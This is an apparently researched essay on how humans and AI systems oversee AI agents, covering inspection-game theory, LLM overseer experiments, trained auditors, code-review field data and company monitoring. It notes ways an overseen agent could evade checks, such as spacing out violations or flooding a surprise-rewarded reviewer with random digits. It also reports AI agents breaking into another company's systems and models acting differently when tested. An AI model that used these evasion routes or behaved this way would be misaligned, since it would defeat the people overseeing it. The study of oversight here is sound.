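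Stopping the checks was sensible here, because D never gave a wrong answer in the reliable games and did not react to being checked. A strategic partner could have waited for the checks to stop, like the trust-based defectors in the simulated populations. With a reliable D, the Opus agents aimed about an eighth of their remaining checks at it, so they checked it in at most about 16 percent of games. That rate would be too low to deter a violation in the inspection game with a deterrence threshold of 25 percent. The experiment therefore shows that language models acting as overseers check a reliable partner less, but it does not test whether a language model being overseen would exploit this.

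### What failures did to the checking

When D failed in the first game and was right in the next ten, most of the models checked more than they did with a partner that made no mistakes. Gemini 3.1 Pro checked about as much as it had without memory. Opus and GPT-5.1 checked less than they had without memory, but more than with a partner that made no mistakes. Sonnet made 2.2 checks per game with or without the early failure, so it does not fit Chen's general description of one failure holding back trust.

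The models also differed in whom they checked. GPT-5.1 raised the share of its checks aimed at D from 7 to 48 percent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 3 to 28 percent. Opus and Sonnet kept spreading their checks over the whole team. This is understandable, because the game never announces that D was wrong. Agents have to infer it from two conflicting answers to the same puzzle, or from the death of a volunteer, which shows only that some part of the password was wrong.

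Sonnet and Opus both aimed a larger share of their checks at D after two failures in a row than after two failures spread apart. When D failed in games 1 and 2, Sonnet aimed 57 percent of its checks at D. When D failed in games 1 and 5, the share was 24 percent, although the second failure was more recent. For Opus, the shares were 53 and 37 percent. The spacing of the failures changed how the models distributed their checks but barely changed the total number.

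Chen suggests that two failures in a row lead the agent to conclude in its summary that D is unreliable. The three right answers D gave between the spread failures may also matter. When D failed in games 4 and 5, after three good games, Opus aimed only 27 percent of its checks at D, although that average includes the games before the failures. The share rose to 39 percent in the last three games, still below the 55 percent that followed two failures at the start. By contrast, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed more suspicious of a partner that failed after a good start than of one that failed at the start.

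An overseer can therefore apply different amounts of scrutiny to the same number of faults. If other models react like Sonnet, an agent that spaced out its violations would attract fewer checks than one that committed them together.

### When too much checking is fatal

Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest score under every schedule of failures. In the games with an unreliable D, its agents made 5.6 checks per game, volunteered less than once per game on average, and survived 44 percent of the time. GPT-5.1's agents made 1.9 checks, volunteered 1.7 times, and survived 84 percent of the time. Ninety-nine percent of the Flash agents' deaths came from rounds in which nobody volunteered.

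Chen concludes that requiring AI agents to check each other as much as possible is not a safety policy when delay is harmful. In this game, someone dies in every round without a volunteer, whereas delaying a code review by an hour usually just means it finishes an hour later. Hesitation caused most of the deaths for every model, including 68 percent of them for GPT-5.1. Flash may also have done badly because it was a weaker player in other ways.

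Each model played only five series of games with a reliable D and ten for each schedule of failures, and Chen treats comparisons between models as descriptive. The puzzles were one- and two-digit arithmetic, so a check nearly always gave the right answer, which is seldom true of code review.

### Training one model to audit another

The models in the escape room already had their habits. Agarwal and colleagues studied how such habits form, by training a solver and an auditor together. In equilibrium, the audit rate is b/g, as in the inspection game. The share of good answers depends only on the auditor's rewards:

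share of good answers = (C − A) / (C + F)

C is the auditor's reward for catching a bad answer, A is the cost of any audit, and F is what the auditor loses by auditing a good answer. The solver's penalty does not appear in the formula, so Tsebelis's result holds here too.

The formula also suggests how the auditor and solver affect each other during training, before their behavior has settled. Let C be 10, A be 1 and F be 0.5. If 30 percent of answers are bad, an audit earns the auditor 1.65 on average (0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 0.5 − 1), so training makes audits more likely. Suppose a heavy penalty then cuts bad answers to 5 percent. An audit now loses the auditor almost 1 on average, so training makes audits less likely, and the solver can start giving more bad answers again.

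Agarwal and colleagues responded by letting the rewards change. A controller picked one of eight sets of rewards and trained both models under it for a while. It then measured the results on separate problems and picked again, favouring sets that had done well recently but sometimes trying others.

### What adaptive rewards achieved

Both models started as copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small open model for programming. The solver wrote Python code for a problem or declined to answer. The auditor read the code and either let it pass or wrote a single test that it expected the code to fail. Reference tests then determined whether the code was correct. The value to the controller was 1 for correct, unflagged code, 0.5 for a caught mistake, 0.1 for a declined problem, −0.3 for a false alarm and −1 for an uncaught mistake.

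The baselines were a solver trained alone for the same number of steps and two solver-auditor pairs with fixed rewards. One pair received simple rewards for being right, while the other used the default set of rewards on which the controller's eight sets were based.

| Training | Wrong code on held-out problems | Wrong code on LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 85% |
| Solver alone | 62% | |
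| Pair, simple fixed rewards | 61% | 84% |
| Pair, default fixed rewards | 60% | |
| Pair, adaptive rewards | 29% | 57% |

Agarwal and colleagues call wrong code a hallucination. Their headline result is that the adaptive pair produced 52 percent fewer hallucinations than the default pair on held-out problems. The 32 percent figure compares the adaptive pair with the pair that had simple fixed rewards, using LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming-contest problems.

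The solver achieved much of this by declining problems, mostly ones it would have gotten wrong. When the researchers forced it to answer the held-out problems it had declined, 86 percent of the answers were wrong, compared with 58 percent when they forced it to answer every problem. But on LiveCodeBench it declined so often that it solved fewer problems overall than the pair with simple fixed rewards, and by the controller's own values it did worse there than the untrained model.

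Each method was trained only once, so luck could account for part of the gap. The baselines also had different incentives to decline. The solver trained alone received no reward for declining, and when the researchers tried a positive reward, it declined nearly everything.

It is also unclear how much the auditor contributed. When Agarwal and colleagues paired solvers and auditors from different stages of the run, later solvers generally did better, but auditors did best about a quarter of the way through training. A smaller, 3-billion-parameter auditor worked about as well with the 7-billion-parameter solver.

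### An auditor that fell silent

The default pair gives the most direct evidence that an AI overseer can stop checking. A little over halfway through training, its auditor let 99.7 percent of answers pass without writing a test. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the commitment problem. As the solver became more competent, correct answers became common, and the fixed rewards gave the auditor too little reason to keep checking.

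Good behaviour by the solver cannot be the whole reason for the auditor's silence. By the paper's own figures, the default pair's solver still wrote wrong code about 60 percent of the time on the held-out problems at the end of training, so the auditor had plenty of faults to catch. It may have been poor at writing tests that exposed a bug, in which case the penalties for speaking up would often have exceeded the rewards. People who are paid to find faults and seldom succeed might give up in the same way. The remedy would then be a better auditor or smaller penalties for failed attempts, and a promise to audit would achieve little.

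### Rewards for surprise

Adaptive rewards keep the auditor working by changing the reward for a catch or a false alarm. Designers could also reward the auditor for each check, whether or not it finds anything. This would be the AI equivalent of v, the value a curious overseer gets from looking.

*Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual method, in which the system receives its ordinary reward plus a bonus that is larger in situations that are new to it. A common measure of newness is the error in the system's own predictions, so a larger error brings a larger bonus.

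Such a bonus has a well-known flaw, which Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) trace through decades of research in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*. A system with a bonus for surprise can get stuck watching random noise, because the noise stays unpredictable however long the system watches. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem. Suppose a coding agent's log contains random digits, and a reviewer earns a point for every digit it fails to predict. However many digits it reads, it will guess wrong nine times in ten on average, so it will keep earning about 0.9 points per digit for reading nonsense. An agent with something to hide could keep this reviewer busy by adding more random digits.

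The standard fix is to reward learning progress, which is the fall in prediction error, rather than the error itself. The reviewer then earns nothing for the random digits. If it learns to predict one of the agent's habits, and its error falls from 50 percent to 10 percent over twenty reviews, it earns a bonus for that 40-point drop and nothing afterwards.

That repair brings back an old problem for oversight. A reliable agent is easy to predict, so a reviewer rewarded only for learning progress soon gets no reward for looking at it. The reviewer's v then falls below the cost of a look, as it does when a human reviewer loses interest. If the agent began to misbehave, looking would bring back the bonus, but a reviewer that had already stopped looking would not receive it.

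Current language-model agents may not be curious even in this limited sense. Amayuelas and colleagues would call a system curious only if it predicts how its surroundings will respond, improves those predictions from what it observes, and chooses actions that it expects to improve them further. The system must also retain what it learned after the text of the session is gone. They argue that today's agents try varied things without learning in this way, because a deployed model's parameters stay fixed, but they leave open whether a model can do some of it within its context. The agents in the escape room did keep a record of their teammates and use it to choose whom to check, but they did so to survive and save coins, not to learn.

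### Tests of curious auditors

Developers test language models by looking for inputs that produce harmful or false output. *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models* notes that human testers are slow and expensive, and that models trained to do the testing tend to find a few inputs that work and then repeat them. Adding a reward for novelty encourages the testing model to try different inputs.

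*CALM* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied this to auditing a model without access to its parameters. The researchers trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to audit models of up to 8 billion parameters, and gave it a bonus for using words that were rare in its earlier prompts. In one of two tasks, the auditor beat earlier methods by more than 35 percent on one model and 50 percent on another. In the second task, ordinary training also reached the goal, and the bonus mainly made the results steadier. *RedRFT* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) later found that a bonus for novelty in the whole prompt works about as well as one applied word by word.

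These auditors earn the bonus for asking novel questions, whatever the other model replies. Amayuelas and colleagues consider bonuses of this kind misdirected, because a system can collect them without learning anything about what it is examining. The auditors also had no choice about whether to audit, because they were trained only to audit. The results are evidence that a novelty bonus helps a machine look in more places, but the studies did not test whether it would lead a machine to give up something in order to check when it could skip checking.

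A better target for the bonus might be how much a result changes the system's beliefs, which statisticians call Bayesian surprise. Random digits would score low by this measure once the system had learned they were random. *AutoDiscovery* (2025) describes a system that uses Bayesian surprise to decide which hypotheses to test in scientific datasets. In a study with human judges, about two thirds of the findings the system rated as surprising also surprised the judges.

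AI overseers that search widely can report patterns that don't exist. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) had AI systems search for patterns in other models' behaviour, such as a tendency to draw orange cats when asked for cats in kitchens. Without a statistical safeguard, between 40 and 95 percent of the patterns the systems reported were false.

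The safeguard was a fixed procedure in which the system spends half its queries searching for patterns, tests each candidate on fresh queries, and reports only those that pass a strict threshold. This reduced false discoveries to around the target of 10 percent, but it also produced 36 percent fewer true discoveries from the same number of queries. Madras and colleagues recovered some of the lost discoveries with a method that adjusts the threshold to the number of patterns tested. Without such a procedure, an AI overseer could report a large number of false findings to its human colleagues.

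### How human and machine overseers compare

**Cost per check.** A machine can usually check a piece of work for much less than an hour of an engineer's time costs. In theory, cheaper checks lower the violation rate without changing the inspection rate. Contrary to the theory, human inspectors in the laboratory inspected more when inspecting paid better. It isn't known whether language models would do the same, because Chen kept the price of a check at one coin. Repeating the game with checks priced at half a coin or two coins would be an easy way to find out.

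AI overseers need to be competent as well as cheap, and AI systems already do very well at some kinds of probing. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) includes a game in which players question an unfamiliar machine and then predict its outputs. Agents built on Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 5 reached the reference score of 100 in at least one of their first five attempts, while the best human player reached 70. The game measures skill at an assigned task, not whether the agents would have probed the machine without being asked.

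People miss more faults after half an hour of watching, and they also miss more when faults are rare. A model with fixed parameters and no memory of earlier cases does its thousandth check the same way as its first. But training can have a similar effect to fatigue if it teaches an auditor that staying silent is usually rewarded. The default auditor did not recover after a rest, as a tired person might, because training had changed its parameters to favor silence.

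**Response to a good record.** Human and AI overseers both check less when things go well. The inspectors in Leipzig kept checking after it was no longer worthwhile for them, and their persistence helped deter theft. Opus and GPT-5.1 behaved more like the calculating overseer in the theory, which makes them cheaper to run and easier to exploit. Models also differ greatly. A firm that replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash with GPT-5.1 would go, perhaps without noticing, from a reviewer that rarely relaxes its checks after a good record to one that almost stops checking.

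A firm can delete an AI overseer's memory, a remedy with no human equivalent. The Opus agents without a summary made 4.9 checks per game, and would have kept doing so however many clean games they had played. But the firm then makes many checks on a partner that needs few, and can't concentrate its checks on a culprit. It might do better to keep the record and use it to direct extra checks, while setting a minimum rate that applies whatever the record shows.

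**Curiosity.** People will pay for information they cannot use, but their interest probably fades when the answer is always the same. Designers choose a machine's bonus, so they could in principle keep it the same for the thousandth look as for the first. But a flat bonus rewards audits even when they are careless. An auditor trained on it could learn to write one trivial test for every answer and collect the bonus each time, much as a reviewer on a quota learns to click "approve".

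An AI overseer may be prone to the same mistakes as the model it checks, and so fail to catch them. In an invented example, a solver makes ten mistakes. An unrelated auditor that catches 80 percent of them misses two. A copy of the solver that cannot detect six of the mistakes and catches 80 percent of the other four misses nearly seven. Agarwal and colleagues built their solver and auditor from the same model and did not measure how far their errors overlapped.

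*RAudit* (Chang and Geng, 2026) found that weaker AI judges hid sycophancy that stronger judges exposed. Sycophancy here means giving up a correct answer under social pressure. A firm that chooses a cheap, weak judge may therefore see less sycophancy than there is and conclude that it can check less.

A single AI model that reviews everything will tend to miss the same kind of fault every time, and an agent in training can learn which kind that is. Human reviewers also miss faults, but which ones they miss varies from person to person. Using several different models as reviewers would help, as would having people check a random sample of the work the AI approved.

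### Can a program keep the promise?

The strongest argument for AI overseers is that a firm can program them to check. Its code repository can call an AI reviewer on every change, or on a hidden random quarter of them, so no engineer has to decide whether a particular change is worth an hour of review. The developer of the coding agent could even read the program that draws the sample, but it has no comparable way to verify that an engineer intends to check.

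Agarwal and colleagues propose a rule of this kind for training. A judge, who could be a person or an outside system, reviews every answer that the auditor flags and a random share of the rest. The random selection happens after both models have acted, and neither sees it. An auditor that stops flagging answers can then no longer hide the solver's mistakes, and each mistake the judge finds can lead to a penalty for both models. If the auditor never flags anything, the random reviews are the only deterrent, so the share reviewed must be above the deterrence threshold, even if the judge never errs.

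However, a program can guarantee only the steps it carries out itself. In the coding experiment, the training program repeatedly called the default auditor, which approved nearly everything. Requiring a call to a language model does not guarantee a careful review, just as requiring a colleague's approval does not. A fixed test suite is easier to enforce because it runs the same tests every time, but it finds only the problems its authors thought to test for.

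Someone also decides whether the AI reviewer runs. Suppose an AI review costs $1 and a firm merges a thousand changes a month. Skipping one review saves only a dollar, but switching the reviewer off saves $1,000 a month with a single decision. After a year of clean reviews, the firm can argue for switching it off in the same way the engineer argues for skipping one review. The firm can also weaken the reviewer by choosing a smaller model or raising the threshold for an alert. When the reviewer does find something, a person with a deadline may still have to decide whether to hold the release.

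So the program replaces thousands of small temptations to skip a review with a few large temptations to change the settings. This is an improvement if outsiders can see when the settings change. An agent's developer cannot tell whether an engineer skipped a particular review, but could learn that the firm had cut its review rate, and fear of being found out gives the firm a reason to keep its promise. If the firm can change the settings in secret, the developer has little more reason to trust the program than a verbal promise.

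Making the program impossible to change would go too far, because the audit rate needed to deter a solver can change during training, and the best results in the coding experiment came from rewards that kept changing. Anyone who can revise the program can also weaken it, so a firm could let its engineers raise the review rate on their own but require an outside party's consent to lower it.

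## What oversight of deployed AI systems shows

Companies that use AI agents every day keep records of who reviewed the agents' work and what happened to it afterwards. Unlike the laboratory experiments, these records cover ordinary work by people with deadlines. But no firm chose at random how closely to supervise its agents, so other changes over the same period could explain many of the patterns. The records also rarely show whether an agent behaved worse because people checked it less.

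### Human review under load

The newest evidence is a survey of reviewers that Newman and colleagues ran in July and August 2026. Compared with before AI-assisted coding, 47 percent said they more often reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to, and 19 percent said this happened less often. Fifty-three percent said they had less patience and focus for reviewing, while 19 percent disagreed.

Reviewing has also lost some of its side benefits. Sixty-two percent of respondents felt that it offered fewer chances to mentor colleagues, and 50 percent that it taught them less about new ways of coding. They were divided on whether it had become less useful for keeping up with their product's code. One interviewee was reluctant to let his AI reviewer run every day without him, because reviewing was his main way of following what was happening in the product. Like the overseer in the theory who monitors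 to learn, he benefits from reading a change even when it has no faults. An AI summary that told him the same things would give him less reason to read the changes himself. Of the developers asked, 79 percent already used AI to help them understand pull requests.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) compares human code review in early 2024, before coding agents were common, with review in the nine months to June 2026. It covers public repositories belonging to 224 organisations that work on AI. In both periods, people reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests that showed no signs of AI use. The share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests that did show signs, though this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor. The clearest drop was among 42 accounts that use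 automation to submit hundreds of pull requests a quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' pull requests in early 2024 and less than 30 percent in the later period, or about 40 percent in repositories that were active throughout.

Where reviews continued, reviewers left fewer comments per line. By June 2026, they left 64 percent fewer on AI-assisted changes than they had on changes in early 2024, and 54 percent fewer on other changes. Bodkin and colleagues see this as a sign of reduced attention, but the median regular contributor was also submitting nearly three times as much code. If the total amount of code grew as much, reviewers were writing at least as many comments as before, spread over far more lines.

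Inside AI companies, declining ability and motivation may weaken oversight, as well as a shortage of time. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote that human researchers are "losing the ability and the will to take true ownership" of research done by models. He added that he barely looks at raw code anymore.

### One company that doubled its output

The most detailed field evidence comes from a single mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests there from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI probably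 accounts for only part of this increase. By comparing developers before and after they started using AI, and allowing for changes that affected everyone, the paper estimates that AI use multiplied the number of pull requests by about 1.46.

The number of human reviewers grew by half while the number of pull requests tripled, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that a person commented on fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

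Applying these shares to the growth in volume gives a rough picture of what happened for every 100 pull requests the company handled at first:

| What people did | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without commenting | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that nobody reviewed grew ninefold. To maintain the same share, they would have had to comment on about 121 instead of 65. A binding promise to review everything would not have given them more time to do that.

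Here, the growing queue seems to have been the main reason overseers checked less, whereas in the theory they check less because the agent has a good record. Some of the change also came from company policy. Late in the period, management decided to send some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, so engineers were not individually choosing to skip those reviews.

### What stable quality figures can hide

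Despite the thinner review, the company's usual measures of quality hardly changed. The share of pull requests merged fell from 91 to 85 percent, which He and colleagues regard as essentially flat. The share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature.

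Perhaps the AI reviewers caught what people used to catch, or perhaps the old reviews had never caught much. Faults may also have gone in unnoticed. Suppose that 2 percent of changes used to be faulty and developers noticed and reverted half of them. If 4 percent are now faulty and developers notice and revert only a quarter, the revert rate is still 1 percent, although the share of faulty changes has doubled. He et al. conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality, since their measures don't capture undiscovered defects, incidents or code that is hard to maintain.

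Counting comments doesn't reliably measure depth of review either. A reviewer may read a clean change carefully and have nothing to add, especially if an AI reviewer has already raised the obvious points. A comment may also come from a person's account without that person having read the change. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 23 percent of those asked how they used AI for review had it generate comments and post them automatically. In their study, He and colleagues removed comments from accounts and templates they recognised as automated, but they could have missed AI-generated comments that people posted as their own.

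There is little sign that reviewers at this company scrutinized AI-written changes less than others. Among changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, those labelled AI-written were about as likely as the others to get a human review. They drew about 9 percent more human comments and took about 20 percent longer to get from the first human review to merging. So the drop in scrutiny seems to have affected all changes. The comparison is harder to make towards the end of the period, when about 90 percent of pull requests had the AI label.

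Research on other repositories is mixed. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that agents' pull requests merge faster on average than people's, although those from four of the five agents it covers get more comments. *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that most open-source pull requests by people working with AI close without any explicit review. Among people working with AI, contributors with little ownership of the code got approval faster and with less scrutiny than core members. This is worrying because they are the least likely to know what a change might break.

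### How supervision changes with experience

People who use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can approve its actions one at a time or let it run without asking. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns (the stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5 percent for new users.

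Anthropic argues that experienced users now supervise differently, letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder, a technology news site, concluded less favorably that they give the agent more freedom without intervening much more often. The reasons for interrupting are consistent with both views, since an interruption is not always evidence that someone was checking the work. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, which Claude itself classified, users supplied missing context or a correction in 32 percent of cases. Another 17 percent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 percent because the user already had enough help.

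The experienced users may also have been unusual from the start. The figures on automatic approval cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February, when Anthropic published the figures, had averaged about five a day. The figures therefore don't show that an ordinary user would relax their oversight in the same way after enough practice.

People seem to be less involved in harder tasks when outside developers build their own agents on Anthropic's models. Some human involvement was apparent in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on complex ones. Approving every step becomes impractical when there are many. The agent can partly compensate by asking for help. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though Anthropic cautions that it may not ask at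 the right moments.

Anthropic published less reassuring figures in August 2026. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission requests. Users approved nearly all the permission requests they received but rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude presented for approval. People seem to check more carefully when the answer is not almost always yes, though they may also reject a harmless plan because they prefer another approach.

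Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which one permission request per session showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6 percent of the time. Their refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests, which is consistent with laboratory research on vigilance. An automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands, regardless of how long the session had lasted. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and independent researchers would need to repeat the comparison before anyone relied on the size of the gap.

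### What automated monitoring costs and covers

In August, Anthropic made that automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. It also stopped charging these users for the extra computation, which it describes as a small number of tokens (fragments of text) per action.

Both sides have a reason to want this check even if the agent never attempts anything dangerous. Customers no longer have to answer permission requests all day, and Anthropic says that organisational users who adopted the check ship about 25 percent more pull requests. Keen users may have adopted it first, so the check may not have caused all of that gain. The benefit resembles the intrinsic value of a look in the inspection game, except that it comes from saved time instead of curiosity.

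Customers can save just as much time by switching off all checks as by using the automated check, which weakens saved time as a reason to keep monitoring. Compared with having no checks, the automated check's only benefit is the harm it prevents, and a customer whose agent has never done any damage may not value that much.

Anthropic monitors its own agents more heavily. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 of these agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. A monitor screens every action before it takes effect. It analysed more than a billion decisions that month and blocked more than 21,000, or about one in 47,000. A second system examines the agents' activity afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person.

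It is unclear from these counts how many harmful actions the monitors missed or how many of the blocked ones were harmless. But the counts help explain why a company might screen everything by machine. Suppose every blocked action would have done harm and, to use an invented price, each check costs one cent. Checking every action would then pay for itself if the average harm prevented were at least $470. If an engineer paid an equally hypothetical $100 an hour spent a minute on each action instead, the average would have to be about $78,000. Checking everything can therefore be worthwhile even if it deters nothing, provided that checks are cheap and agents would sometimes do serious harm without them.

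The closest measure of the total resources used for oversight is the share of computing power that Anthropic devotes to safety. In a sample week in July, this was about 6 percent of the computing power for AI research, and about 12 percent for research that AI systems carried out. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes this as computing power for safety monitoring, but The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* describes it as computing power for safety work in general, so monitoring probably accounts for only part of it. These shares are not enough to calculate how much computing power one check uses.

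### Whether price or incidents expanded monitoring

Checks became cheaper in the same summer that serious incidents occurred, so timing alone doesn't show which led companies to monitor more. OpenAI's changes, though, look like a response to an incident. In July 2026, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ghaffary reports that OpenAI paused some of its training after discovering this. In August, it set a goal of monitoring the reasoning of all its AI workloads that are connected to tools. In September, according to The Business Times, it said it would regularly publish reports on unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models.

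Anthropic's change to Claude Code looks more like a response to the limits of human attention, since the company justified it largely by how often people approve requests without reading them. The software company that doubled its output is a clearer case. Automated review overtook human review there within months of the new target, and He and colleagues attribute the shift to the volume of work and mention no incident. Anthropic had a similar problem with its own code, where human review had become the constraint on output by June, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

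These cases suggest that companies automate routine checks because people are too scarce and expensive, and that they start monitoring previously unmonitored work in response to incidents. After a year without incidents, an automated check will still be cheaper than an engineer, but the memory of earlier incidents may fade, and the monitoring they prompted could then look wasteful. Regular figures on monitoring coverage would show whether this happens. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers a first snapshot, and the company plans to publish such figures regularly.

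### Who could enforce a company's promises

A company can monitor everything and still ignore what it finds. Anthropic once pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but only Anthropic could enforce the pledge, and it removed it in February 2026. A pause costs far more than an inspection, especially if competitors keep working, so a company is much more tempted to abandon a promise to pause than a promise to inspect. In June, Anthropic called for a verifiable global mechanism to slow or pause the development of the most advanced AI, The Next Web reports. Such a mechanism would also hold back Anthropic's competitors.

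A company that drops its promise to act on what it finds can also have less reason to look for problems, because an audit is less useful if the company would carry on regardless of the results. Companies may still stop when an incident alarms them, as OpenAI did in the summer, but nobody can count on that.

In September, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to having independent evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic plans to give several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, so that they can verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor the figures it publishes. The companies can still withdraw that access, but the evaluators would notice. Like a fixed inspection schedule, this commitment is therefore easier to verify than a private one.

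How the evaluators could respond to a broken promise depends on whether they may speak publicly. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has already published criticism of an Anthropic risk report. METR objected in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it. The review accounted for changes METR expected Anthropic to make to the report. Such criticism can embarrass a company into correcting a document, but it cannot stop a release.

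Bodkin and colleagues warn that evaluators may also hold back if they depend on the company for income or continued access. They would prefer mandatory audits by auditors the company does not choose, with a new test of whether people understand the work they approve. Anthropic and OpenAI already hold certificates under an international standard for managing AI, but audits under that standard check whether management processes exist, not what staff understand.

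In a "comprehension audit", the people responsible for a piece of research would have to explain it to independent auditors at short notice, without help from AI. If they failed, the company would have to hold back any release that depended on that work. Auditing a random sample of projects would keep the burden manageable. If a quarter of all projects would fail, 17 audits would have a 99 percent chance of exposing at least one failure. If only 5 percent would fail, the company would need 90 audits for the same chance.

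The consequences are fixed in advance, so the company would have less room to excuse itself after a failure. But Bodkin and colleagues leave enforcement of the limits to the company's engineering and research leaders, while the auditors check compliance. Unless a law requires the audits, a company about to miss a release date could abandon the scheme, just as it could abandon a pledge to pause.

Government involvement does not always solve this. In late September, six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, so ignoring it would break no law. Earlier that month, President Trump had rejected the idea of new rules, according to Ghaffary, so it is hard to believe that the federal government would punish a company for breaking the accord.

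Illinois has gone further with a law that requires audits from 2028. This is the strongest of these commitments on paper because a company can cancel its own policy but not a law. The state could still weaken the law or fail to enforce it, but it would have to change the law in public. Until the audits begin, nobody can observe whether they are thorough or change how companies behave.

### What experts expect

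Monitoring may reveal less in future, even if overseers do all the monitoring they promised. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, non-profit organisations and universities for *Loss of Oversight*, a report for the UK government's AI Security Institute. They conclude that today's oversight relies on features of AI systems that may not last, and identify more than twenty ways oversight could get worse.

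The most important of these features is that current models write out much of their reasoning in ordinary text. A monitor can read this text and sometimes see that a model is cheating when its actions alone would look innocent. Taylor and colleagues consider this text the most informative signal available to monitors, but they expect changes in how developers train and build models to put it at risk. Future systems might also store memories in a form that people cannot read.

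Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave differently, which already casts doubt on some audits. Methods that examine a model's internal workings might eventually help, and companies have begun to use the simplest ones in their products. Taylor and colleagues judge the more advanced methods too immature to make up for losses elsewhere.

These are judgements about the future rather than measurements. The experts disagreed about whether models will stop reasoning in text, and about how much weight to give a model's misbehaviour in a staged test. Taylor personally thinks current oversight is fairly decent, and describes it as "Not great, not terrible". People who study how oversight fails may also be quicker than others to see ways it could fail.

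If the experts are right, monitoring could become more expensive again even as computing gets cheaper. An overseer whose monitor misses more violations has to inspect more cases to deter the agent, and if the monitor misses too many, even inspecting every case will not deter it. OpenAI aims to monitor the reasoning behind all its tool-connected work, but if its models stopped reasoning in readable text, it could monitor every workload and still detect very little.
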